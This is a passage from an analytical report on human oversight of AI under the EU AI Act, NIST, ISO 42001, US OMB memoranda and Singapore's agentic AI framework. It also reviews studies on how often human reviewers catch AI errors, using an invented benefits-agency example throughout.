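| Override | Replaces the output with a different decision | Marks a flagged claim as sound |
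| Reverse | Undoes an output that has taken effect | Restores the payment and sends the arrears |
| Safe state | Stops the system without causing new harm | Halts the model while payments continue |

The agency's caseworkers cannot currently overrule a flag by ignoring it, because the flag itself suspends the payment. To make that possible, the software company would have to separate the flag from the suspension.

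An output is harder to reverse if it sets off others. The suspension might trigger a debt letter and a message to the claimant's landlord, and restoring the payment would not withdraw either one. The system therefore has to track what followed from each flag. AESIA advises recording both the action the system proposed or took and the action a person finally chose, which would at least show how often caseworkers disagreed with the model.

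Whether a state is safe depends on whose safety is at stake. If the model stops and unscored claims wait until it restarts, the agency loses no money to fraud, but honest claimants go unpaid. Another of AESIA's examples is a smart insulin pump, where cutting the power could leave a patient without treatment. AESIA wants both a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a continuity plan for restoring the service. At the benefits agency, that plan might keep payments going while staff check a sample of claims by hand.

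NIST's framework has a comparable outcome, Manage 2.4. An organisation that achieves it has the means to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. It has also assigned that responsibility to people who understand it. Manage 2.4 concerns the whole system, and a separate outcome on monitoring covers appeal and override. An agency that worked only on Manage 2.4 might be able to switch off its model but have no quick way to correct one claimant's suspension.

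Under the European rules, the provider supplies the stop control (Article 14), and the deployer must suspend use if a risk or malfunction arises (Article 26).

Outsiders can't easily check whether an overseer could overturn an output in practice. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that a regulator can verify this no better than a client can. That seems too pessimistic about the mechanical steps, since an inspector could watch the agency lift a test suspension and time each stage until the money arrived. It is much harder to test whether a tired caseworker would notice a real error.

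### Two people for a biometric match

Remote biometric identification identifies people by comparing their biometric data with a database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. A typical system matches faces from a camera against a list of wanted people. Article 14(5) forbids the deployer to act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

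Adding a second reviewer can catch many of the false matches that the first one accepts. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 1%. But reviewers' mistakes are often related. A man who closely resembles the suspect may fool every reviewer, and a second reviewer who knows the first one's answer may just agree with it. If the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, both will still accept 10% of false matches.

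CEN-CENELEC's draft has a clause on mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent. Another covers "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which suggests that the software should block a match until the reviews are complete. A block is stronger than a written instruction because an officer in a hurry cannot skip it.

The requirement for separate verification by two people does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are among the uses where a wrong match can do the most damage, as it may lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. Systems covered by this exception must still meet the rest of Article 14.

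### Approval points for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in a series of steps, using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. The fraud model at the benefits agency produces one score per claim, but an agent in its place might search tax records, write to an employer, amend the file and stop the payment after a single instruction.

Singapore issued a governance framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's powers and access in advance and define "significant checkpoints" where a person has to approve the next step. IMDA, the Singaporean authority that wrote the framework, gives high-stakes and irreversible actions as examples. The company LatticeFlow AI, which summarises the framework as a list of controls, includes changes to sensitive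 data, deletions, external messages and payments.

IMDA added case studies in May. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026), by the law firm Rajah & Tann, describes several of them. The firm's head of technology contributed to the update. Dayos, a business automation company, has an agent that handles internal IT requests. The company rates each type of request by how severe its impact is, how reversible it is, and whether a person can feasibly oversee it. The agent resets passwords by itself, and staff audit the results. For riskier repairs, it proposes a solution and waits for approval. It cannot act at all on the riskiest requests, such as changes to access permissions.

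The benefits agency could sort its agent's work in the same way. The agent might send reminders about missing documents without approval, need a caseworker's consent to suspend a payment, and have no power to change a claimant's bank details.

A system also needs a rule for what happens when the approver does not answer. OpenAI advises developers of agents that work within an agreed scope to pause ambiguous or high-risk actions for approval and to "fail closed", so that the action does not go ahead if the review times out. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns that agents can stall indefinitely if an approval process has no time limit or fallback.

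Failing closed, or blocking an action until a person approves it, suits only some of the benefits agency's actions. If nobody approves a suspension, the claimant is still paid, but if nobody approves a payment, the cautious default harms her by leaving her with nothing. For payments, the agency would need a second approver or a provisional payment.

### Approval at an agent's speed

If the agent works through 1,000 claims at 30 steps each, and a caseworker spends 20 seconds approving each step, the 30,000 approvals would take about 167 hours, or 21 working days. Twenty seconds is too short to check a tax record, so the agency would pay for that time without getting the records checked.

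If the agency requires approval only for the one step that decides each claim, there are 1,000 approvals. A caseworker could spend five minutes on each and finish in about 83 hours. That takes half as long in total and gives each approval 15 times as much time.

IMDA similarly regards continuous review of all workflows as impractical at scale and warns of alert fatigue in its framework, according to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*. Step-by-step approval can still work for an agent that takes a few slow, consequential actions, but if an agent takes thousands, the organisation has to choose which steps need approval.

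Checkpoints for human approval can miss problems. An agent might misread a tax record in step 4 and rely on the error until step 29, when it asks a caseworker to approve a suspension. The request will look reasonable unless the caseworker can see where the figure came from. Minor changes can also add up to a serious one without triggering a checkpoint.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, combines approvals with automated monitoring. By default, it asks for approval before it edits files, runs commands, makes network requests or uses external tools, and it explains complex commands in plain English. These actions make up much of a coding agent's work, so users have a reason to approve whole classes of them in advance. According to Rajah & Tann, a suspicious command still needs a person's approval even if the user has already approved others of its kind. The firm describes the controls but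 does not report how many harmful commands they caught.

GovTech, the Singaporean government's technology agency, restricted its coding assistants before relying on human approval. In the first phase, only its own employees could use them, on low-risk systems and without external tools. It used what it learned to reduce the mental load on approvers before a wider release.

The timing condition still applies between checkpoints. For example, the agency's agent might change 30 records a minute, and a monitor might detect a fault after two minutes. If a caseworker then takes ten minutes to press stop, the agent will have changed 360 records. If the monitor instead pauses the agent as soon as it detects the fault, the agent will have changed 60. The caseworker can then take as long as she needs to decide whether to restart it and which changes to reverse.

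## What the people overseeing AI must know and be allowed to do

The rules on overseers cover both knowledge and authority, because a stop control is of little use to a caseworker who cannot tell when to press it or who must ask her manager first. These rules are much shorter than those on system design and leave most of their key terms undefined.

### What the overseer has to understand

Article 14(4) of the AI Act requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables overseers to do five things. The last two are overruling and stopping the system. The first three, in the European Commission's consolidated text, concern what overseers understand:

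- the system's relevant capacities and limitations, so that they can monitor it and detect anomalies or unexpected performance (point a);
- their own possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which is automation bias (point b);
- what the output means, given the interpretation tools available (point c).

Under point (a), the caseworker at the benefits agency should know that the fraud model tends to misclassify back pay as undeclared income. She can learn this from the software company or, slowly, from her own cases. The agency cannot train her on a weakness the company has not disclosed, which is one reason the duty falls on the provider.

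Point (b) requires overseers to be aware of automation bias, but not to resist it. A caseworker could define the term correctly in a quiz and still accept every flag when busy.

Point (c) is harder than it looks, because even a good model can produce mostly wrong flags. Suppose the agency scores 30,000 claims a month, of which 300 are fraudulent. The model flags 240 of the fraudulent claims and 2% of the 29,700 honest ones, or 594. That makes 834 flags a month, about 40 per working day. Only 29% of them concern fraud, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1. A caseworker who has heard that the model correctly clears 98% of honest claims might wrongly assume that a flag is almost certainly correct.

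### One sentence for the deployer

Under paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must give the job of oversight to "natural persons". These people must have the "necessary" competence, training and authority, and the deployer must also give them the support they need. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the 2026 amendments did not change this wording.

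"Natural persons" means human beings. The agency could use a second AI system to look for faults in the first, but it could not assign the oversight duty to the second system.

The Act does not define the other terms. In ordinary usage, the caseworker has authority if she can lift a suspension without someone else's consent. Support plausibly includes enough time, access to the claimant's file and a technician who answers her questions. An inspector might conclude that an agency with two caseworkers and thousands of flags had not given the caseworkers the necessary support. The agency could reply that paragraph 3 preserves its freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The inspector has the better argument, since freedom to choose the means would not normally cancel the duty to provide support, but the Act does not define the boundary between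 the two.

Organisations also differ in what they accept as proof. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), reports that teams often assume an organisational chart is enough. A chart might show who the caseworker's manager is, but not whether she understands the model or can overrule it.

### AI literacy after the 2026 amendment

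Article 4 of the Act is broader than Article 26(2). It covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones, and extends to contractors who operate a system on an organisation's behalf. It has applied since February 2025, so it already covers the benefits agency. Article 26(2) will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The 2026 amendment weakened the AI literacy obligation in Article 4. The original wording, quoted in Better Regulation's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff, to the organisation's "best extent". The new text, quoted in *AI literacy* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, requires measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Lawmakers also specified that organisations do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy.

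According to the Bundesnetzagentur, Article 4 does not require standardised training, external certification or an AI officer. The regulator still advises organisations to record what training they gave, how long it lasted and who took part, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed. Before the amendment, *EU Commission AI Literacy Questions and Answers* warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". That advice is still sensible, but it is harder to enforce under the new wording.

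The added sentence limits only the obligation in Article 4. Article 26(2) still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence. An agency could comply with Article 4 by putting all its staff through an online course on AI, but breach Article 26(2) if the caseworker finished the course unable to interpret a flag.

### Proficiency in the voluntary standards

NIST's framework has four outcomes on this subject:

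- GOVERN 2.2: staff and partners receive training in AI risk management that enables them to do their duties.
- GOVERN 3.2: policies define and distinguish the roles of people who work with AI systems and people who oversee them.
- MAP 3.4: the organisation defines, assesses and documents how operators become proficient with the system.
- MAP 3.5: it does the same for its oversight processes.

The last two outcomes include assessment, which Article 26(2) leaves implicit. In its playbook of ways to reach each outcome, NIST suggests certification procedures for operating a system within a defined context. It also suggests testing oversight practices for validity and reliability, and retesting them after extensive changes. To follow these suggestions, the agency would have to find out whether its review procedure catches wrongful suspensions, as well as whether its caseworkers attended a course.

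NIST recommends separate proficiency standards for operating a system and for overseeing it. The benefits agency's caseworker does some of both, because she works through individual flags and is also the person most likely to notice a strange pattern across them. If nobody else watches the daily totals, the agency should put that task in her job description and train her for it.

The caseworker does not need to understand machine learning for any of this. Under MAP 3.4, NIST observes that experts who work with an AI system, such as doctors, contribute their knowledge of medicine and will probably not need a background in data science. The caseworker similarly contributes her knowledge of how back pay appears on a payslip. She needs a few facts about the model, including how often its flags are wrong, but much of her value as an overseer comes from knowing details about claims that the model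 does not capture.

NIST may move GOVERN 3.2 or change its heading when it revises the framework, because GOVERN 3.2 belongs to a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility.

ISO/IEC 42001 deals with competence more generally. Clause 7.2 requires an organisation to determine what competence its people need, ensure that they have it through education, training or experience, and keep evidence. Clause 7.3 covers awareness, including of the organisation's AI policy. An organisation cannot exclude either clause, but it decides what level of competence is needed.

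NIST matches its outcomes to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 in a table that pairs GOVERN 2.2 and MAP 3.4 with clause 7.2. The table pairs GOVERN 3.2 with several items, including the controls on roles, human resources and objectives for responsible use. For MAP 3.5, the oversight outcome, it lists only controls on development processes, technical documentation and information for users. *Human resources*, by the British consultancy AvISO, gives the guidance on the human resources control. Under that guidance, the necessary staff "can include" people in oversight roles, so an auditor could not fault an organisation merely for leaving those roles off its list.

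### The training clauses of the two US memoranda

The federal memoranda each have a short clause on training operators, the US term for overseers. The clause in M-24-10 has two sentences, and OMB kept much of it in M-25-21:

| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What agencies must ensure | "sufficient training, assessment, and oversight" for operators | "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" for operators |
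| Use of the output | Operators interpret and act on it | The same |
| Automation bias | Operators "combat any human-machine teaming issues (such as automation bias)" | No mention |
| Risk | The "human-based components" of the system "effectively manage risks" | Operators "manage associated risks" |
| Frequency | Training "should" be periodic, at intervals the agency chooses | The same, but "periodic" is now also in the "must" sentence |
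| Content | Training "should" be specific to the product or service and its use | The same, with "system" in place of "product" |

The newer clause is slightly stricter on frequency. Under M-24-10, an agency that trained its operators well but only once could have argued that repeating the training was just a recommendation. An agency can no longer argue this, but it still chooses how often to repeat the training and could choose a long interval.

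The removal of the reference to automation bias matters more. An agency can still cover it in training, and arguably should, because over-reliance is one of the risks associated with an AI output. But if a course leaves it out, an official reviewing the course against M-25-21 can't cite any wording that requires it. M-25-21 also drops the word "effectively", which was the clearest sign that training should improve how well people manage risk.

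The stronger wording was binding only briefly. OMB gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to follow the minimum practices in M-24-10, with extensions of up to a year for some uses, and replaced the memorandum four months after that deadline.

Both memoranda require agencies to train and assess operators, while Article 26(2) does not explicitly require assessment. Neither memorandum's training clause gives operators any authority. M-25-21 addresses authority only indirectly, by requiring human oversight and intervention "suitable for high-impact use cases".

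### Writing the role down

AESIA's guide to Article 14 is more concrete, listing 32 documents for an organisation to prepare. The deployer writes 12 of them, alone or jointly, including a governance model for the period of use, an explanation of how much autonomy the system has, and a procedure suited to that level of autonomy. The governance model should contain a training plan that covers the system's design measures, its monitoring screens and the governance arrangements, with an evaluation to check that people have learned the material.

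To counter automation bias, AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The provider builds it, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training to see who notices the errors. In one example, a system proposes an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official has to spot the error, mark it and give the correct range. AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live work could harm a real family. Trainees may therefore realise they are being tested and pay more attention than usual.

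Planting more errors makes a weak caseworker less likely to pass the test by luck. Suppose the agency plants ten wrong flags of equal difficulty and sets the pass mark at eight. A caseworker who normally catches six in ten would pass about 17% of the time. With 20 wrong flags and a pass mark of 16, she would pass about 5% of the time. The test also needs correct flags, or a caseworker could get full marks by rejecting everything.

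None of AESIA's 32 documents is a job description for a single overseer, but the governance model would be a natural place for one. The benefits agency's might read:

| Part of the role | Wording | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| What she sees | For each flag, the caseworker sees the main reasons for it, the claimant's documents and the date the next payment is due. She also sees the daily number of suspensions and how many of them staff have lifted. | Article 14(4)(a) and (c) |
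| What she may change without permission | She may lift any suspension and release the arrears. She may pause all new suspensions if the daily total reaches twice the usual level. She records a short reason whether she agrees or disagrees with the model. | "Authority" in Article 26(2); Article 14(4)(d) and (e) |
| What she may not change | She may not alter the threshold for a flag or restart the model after a pause. | GOVERN 3.2 |
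| When she must escalate | She tells the duty manager the same day if she pauses suspensions, finds the same error in three files in a week, or cannot finish a file before the next payment is due. If nobody answers within two hours, the claimant's payment continues. | Escalation paths under GOVERN 2.2; "support" in Article 26(2) |
| How she is trained | Before starting, she learns the model's known weaknesses and the share of its flags that are wrong, and takes a test with planted errors. She repeats the test twice a year and after each major update. | Article 14(4)(b); clause 7.2; M-25-21, if the agency were federal |

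The thresholds and intervals are invented, and the agency would have to set its own. The caseworker must give reasons whether she agrees or disagrees with the model, because if she had to justify only her disagreements, agreeing would always be quicker.

### Expertise, time and protection

None of these texts sets a minimum level of expertise or a minimum time per case. The agency could assign oversight to someone who joined last month, as long as it could defend that person's competence as "necessary" for the task. If two caseworkers each spend seven and a half hours a day reviewing and share 40 flagged cases a day, they have about 22 minutes for each case. If the agency moves one of them to another team, the other has about 11 minutes per case, with the same training and formal authority as before.

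Protection for an overseer who often disagrees with the system is the least developed of the three. With the error rate in the earlier example, a caseworker who judged every file correctly would lift about seven suspensions in ten. A manager who measured quality by agreement with the model would rate her the worst on the team and might move her to other work. The word "authority" in Article 26(2) arguably rules this out, since she has little real authority if she can lose the job for using it, but the Act contains no explicit rule on this.

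Other safeguards cover matters more serious than routine disagreement. The AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. NIST suggests similar protection for insiders who report "perceived serious problems" with AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on reporting concerns. These provisions don't clearly help a caseworker who lifts a suspension because the claimant's payslips are in order, since she is doing her job rather than reporting a serious problem.

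There is a good case for leaving these matters to each organisation. The Bundesnetzagentur argues that no single solution fits every organisation, because systems, risks, tasks and staff knowledge differ so much. Requiring a qualification in data science might exclude doctors who would be excellent overseers of a diagnostic tool. A legal minimum of ten minutes per case would be too long for an obvious duplicate claim and far too short for a self-employed claimant's accounts, and managers might treat it as the normal allowance. Detailed training rules would also go out of date as the systems changed.

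The organisation that decides how much competence and time is enough has a conflict of interest, because it also pays for both. A claimant cannot know whether the person who reviewed her case had 22 minutes or two. The Bundesnetzagentur confirms that Article 4 does not involve regular advance checks of literacy measures, so authorities may not know either. They may look closely only after people have lost money, when it is hard to prove that better training would have helped.

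The variety among organisations is a convincing reason not to set a single figure for every hospital, bank and benefits office, but a much weaker reason not to make each of them set its own figure and keep to it. Clause 7.2 and MAP 3.4 already work roughly this way for competence, since the organisation chooses the level but has to document it. Lawmakers could extend this to time per case and to the treatment of overseers who disagree. An inspector could then ask the benefits agency why it had halved the time for each file, and whether the caseworker it moved was the one who lifted the most suspensions.

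## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

Human review can make decisions better or worse, because a reviewer may accept a wrong output or override a correct one. The AI Act mentions only the risk that people accept too many outputs. Whether review reduces the total number of errors depends on how often reviewers make each mistake and how many outputs were wrong to begin with.

### Hits and false overrides

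Reviewing AI outputs is a detection task, like looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. The **hit rate** is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the **false-override rate** is the same share for correct outputs.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 yes-or-no outputs and 5% of them are wrong. The reviewer overrides 30% of the wrong outputs and 4% of the right ones. Every override reverses the output, so it corrects a wrong output but spoils a right one. The last column shows the same reviewer with a false-override rate of 1%:

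| | No review | 4% false overrides | 1% false overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected, of 500 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Wrong outputs left in place | 500 | 350 | 350 |
| Right outputs spoiled, of 9,500 | 0 | 380 | 95 |
| Total errors | 500 | 730 | 445 |

If the reviewer wrongly overrides 4% of correct outputs, review raises the number of errors by almost half. She has some skill, since she is over seven times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. But correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so she introduces more errors than she fixes.

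The break-even condition follows from the table. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-override rate. Review corrects a share *p × h* of all outputs and spoils a share *(1 − p) × f*. It reduces errors only if

**p × h > (1 − p) × f**, which is the same as **h / f > (1 − p) / p**

When 5% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer's hit rate has to be more than 19 times the false-override rate for correct overrides to outnumber false ones. A reviewer with a 30% hit rate must therefore keep the false-override rate below about 1.6%. If the provider improves the system so that only 1% of outputs are wrong, the limit falls to about 0.3%.

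In other words, more than half of the overrides have to be correct. In the example, 28% are correct at the higher false-override rate and 61% at the lower one. An organisation can estimate this share by rechecking a sample of overrides, even if it doesn't know how many errors its reviewers missed.

The number of overrides is a much poorer guide. The reviewer with 4% false overrides makes 530 overrides in total, equal to 5.3% of all outputs. A manager who knew that 5% of outputs were wrong might conclude that the reviewer was catching nearly every error. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers correct outputs, why they do so and how long they take. It warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a good sign, and recommends a qualitative review of cases as well.

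The condition counts all errors equally, which is often unreasonable. If leaving a wrong output in place does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as changing a right one to a wrong one, even the reviewer with 730 errors is worth having.

The result also depends on which outputs people review. At the invented benefits agency, the model flags 834 claims a month, and 594 of those flags are wrong. A caseworker with the same 30% and 4% rates would lift about 178 wrongful suspensions and about 10 justified ones. She does far more good than harm because most of the flags are wrong. She can't catch the 60 fraudulent claims the model didn't flag, because they never reach her.

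### What researchers have found since Green's critique

The researcher Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on reviewers in his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argued that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggested they cannot. Requiring oversight could then do harm by making a faulty tool look safe. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

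Later experiments support his doubt about the assumption, though they do not show that people simply obey machines. In some of them, people ignored good advice.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran one of the largest such experiments. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third worked without AI, another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

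Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women over men. That tendency disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model they discriminated against women.

Yet participants did not follow either model closely. The conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades were two points apart. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicants had added numbers or how much those applicants had repaid in a lending game, and most participants would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather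 than automation bias.

People can override an AI very often and still discriminate in the direction it suggests. Participants' overrides partly followed their own preferences. In interviews, they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much closer agreement with a biased system. They analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people in the United States, recruited online. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. Picking three meant taking more candidates from one group than from the other.

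Without AI, participants favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs 49% of the time. That rose to 90% when the simulated AI recommended only White candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI had a milder bias, modelled on real language models, it favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them.

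Review appeared to fail almost completely in the American experiment, where the four qualified candidates were about equally good by design. Accepting the AI's choice never meant interviewing a worse candidate, so no single decision was clearly wrong. The bias was visible only across many decisions, and each participant made four. In the European experiment, differences between applicants affected participants' pay, which gave participants a reason to think for themselves. The American result is strong evidence that case-by-case review won't detect a biased pattern, but weaker evidence that reviewers would accept a plainly bad candidate.

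Hiring is an important test because employers rely heavily on human review. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

### When the right answer is clear

People catch more AI errors when an output is clearly right or wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public on an identification task with AI advice. When the task was easy and the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, which gives hit rates of about 92% and 82%. These rates are close to a best case because the participants could probably have answered correctly without help.

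The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. People corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and so did people with a favourable attitude to AI. An agency that makes caseworkers fill in a long form to lift a suspension, but lets them confirm one with a click, should expect them to correct fewer wrongful suspensions.

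Experts working on familiar tasks seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All of the four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer and earned more by working fast. When experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker.

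Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that found that public officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. At the benefits agency, a caseworker who already distrusts self-employed claimants might accept wrong flags against them and question correct flags against others, a pattern that her overall rate of catching wrong flags would not show.

Experiments also last minutes or hours, while an overseer may do the job for years. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical work uses artificial verification tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. Behaviour can change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their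 old habits.

### Mixed results in medicine

Medical studies, unlike hiring studies, often have a later test that shows who was right. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Working in pairs without AI, they found 81% of the cancers and correctly cleared 67% of the healthy women. With AI support, they found 75% and cleared 86%.

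The radiologists missed 23 more cancers and raised 71 fewer false alarms, so total errors fell from 196 to 148. On these numbers, the AI did more harm than good if missing a cancer is more than about three times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, and most people would probably say it is.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed studies of doctors who use AI and found the clearest benefits in narrow visual tasks. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 55% of patients when software pointed out suspicious tissue and in 40% without it. Evidence of harm came from smaller or weaker studies, some of which found that doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A doctor can therefore do better on average with an AI and still do worse on the cases where it errs, which are the cases that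 oversight is meant to catch.

### How the Swedish mammography trial divided the work

The strongest favourable evidence comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its final results in *The Lancet*, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

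In the AI group, the software scored each examination for cancer risk. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, which implies that roughly nine examinations in ten had a single reader.

Sánchez gives the results of the trial's separate analyses:

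| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group had a larger share of its cancers detected, with no increase in false alarms, so the result is an improvement however one weighs missed cancers against false alarms. The difference between the groups in cancers diagnosed between screenings was too small to rule out chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI support was no worse on this measure, and it showed that. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

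Even so, the trial doesn't show how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so the gain could come from the software, the radiologists or the way they shared the work. The trial is good evidence for this workflow with these specialists, but weaker evidence for the effect of adding a reviewer to an existing system.

A benefits agency could copy the idea by sending the most harmful suspensions to two caseworkers and the rest to one. Learning whether the change had worked would be harder than in cancer screening, because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually, but if an honest claimant gives up after a wrongful suspension, the agency's data may never show the error.

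### Warnings, explanations, training and second readers

A warning alone seems to do little. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but participants still followed it as often as the fair model.

Explanations do not consistently help reviewers catch errors. The participants in that experiment could also see how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, cite earlier work in which people accepted AI advice more readily when it came with an explanation but were no more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested whether it helped to make people consider an AI's arguments for both possible answers. It concludes that it is not simple to help people who know an AI is usually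 right.

Daish and colleagues asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole in three conditions: without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart explaining the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The recommendations were designed to be right half the time. The chart did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI (57% with it and 59% without it), and it made the tool harder to use. But the researchers report that participants became fairer, because the gap between their accuracy on Black and White candidates narrowed.

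There is a problem with this result. Participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with AI and 32 with the chart. The researchers measured the size of each participant's gap regardless of its direction, so random mistakes add to the average gap and do not cancel out. The fewer the decisions, the larger the gap that chance produces. The last row below gives the gap to expect from someone who is right 60% of the time on every candidate, whatever their race:

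| | No AI | AI | AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Average gap between Black and White candidates | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Chance could account for the whole improvement. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged the effect of the unequal numbers non-significant, but the improvement is too close to what chance would produce to dismiss that explanation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that bias explanations make reviewers fairer.

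Training doesn't reliably protect people from AI errors either. Sánchez includes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. All of them had the training, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious racial associations before screening CVs. Taking the test appeared to shift choices by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

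Second readers help most when they work independently, and an AI can be one of them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set limit, the case went to a joint discussion even when both radiologists had cleared it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. It kept the AI from influencing the radiologists' first judgement while ensuring that they did not overlook a high score. A caseworker could likewise record her own view of a claim before seeing the model's flag, although this would take longer and would work only where she has other information to judge.

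### The objection to "awareness"

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this requirement is too weak and too narrow.

The requirement on awareness of automation bias in Article 14 of the EU AI Act is weak because a provider may treat it as a duty to notify. The provider could put a paragraph on the bias in the manual and consider the requirement met. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the article should require more, since it also demands effective oversight. On their reading, a provider must take measures that make the bias less likely and check that they work.

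The duty also falls only on the provider, when it should fall on the deployer as well or instead. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but tiredness, workload and accountability also cause automation bias, and the deployer has more influence over those. Some remedies don't depend on awareness of the bias. For example, a caseworker may catch more errors if she has half as many files, even if she learns nothing new about the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read a matching duty for deployers into Article 26, which requires competent and supported overseers, but that article doesn't mention the bias.

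They are also concerned that the Act names only this bias. A provider that wants to be safe might design the system to make overseers doubt every output. Suppose a prominent warning makes overseers more aware of automation bias and raises the hit rate in the 10,000-output example from 30% to 40%, but also raises false overrides from 1% to 3%. Total errors would rise from 445 to 585, which is worse than no review.

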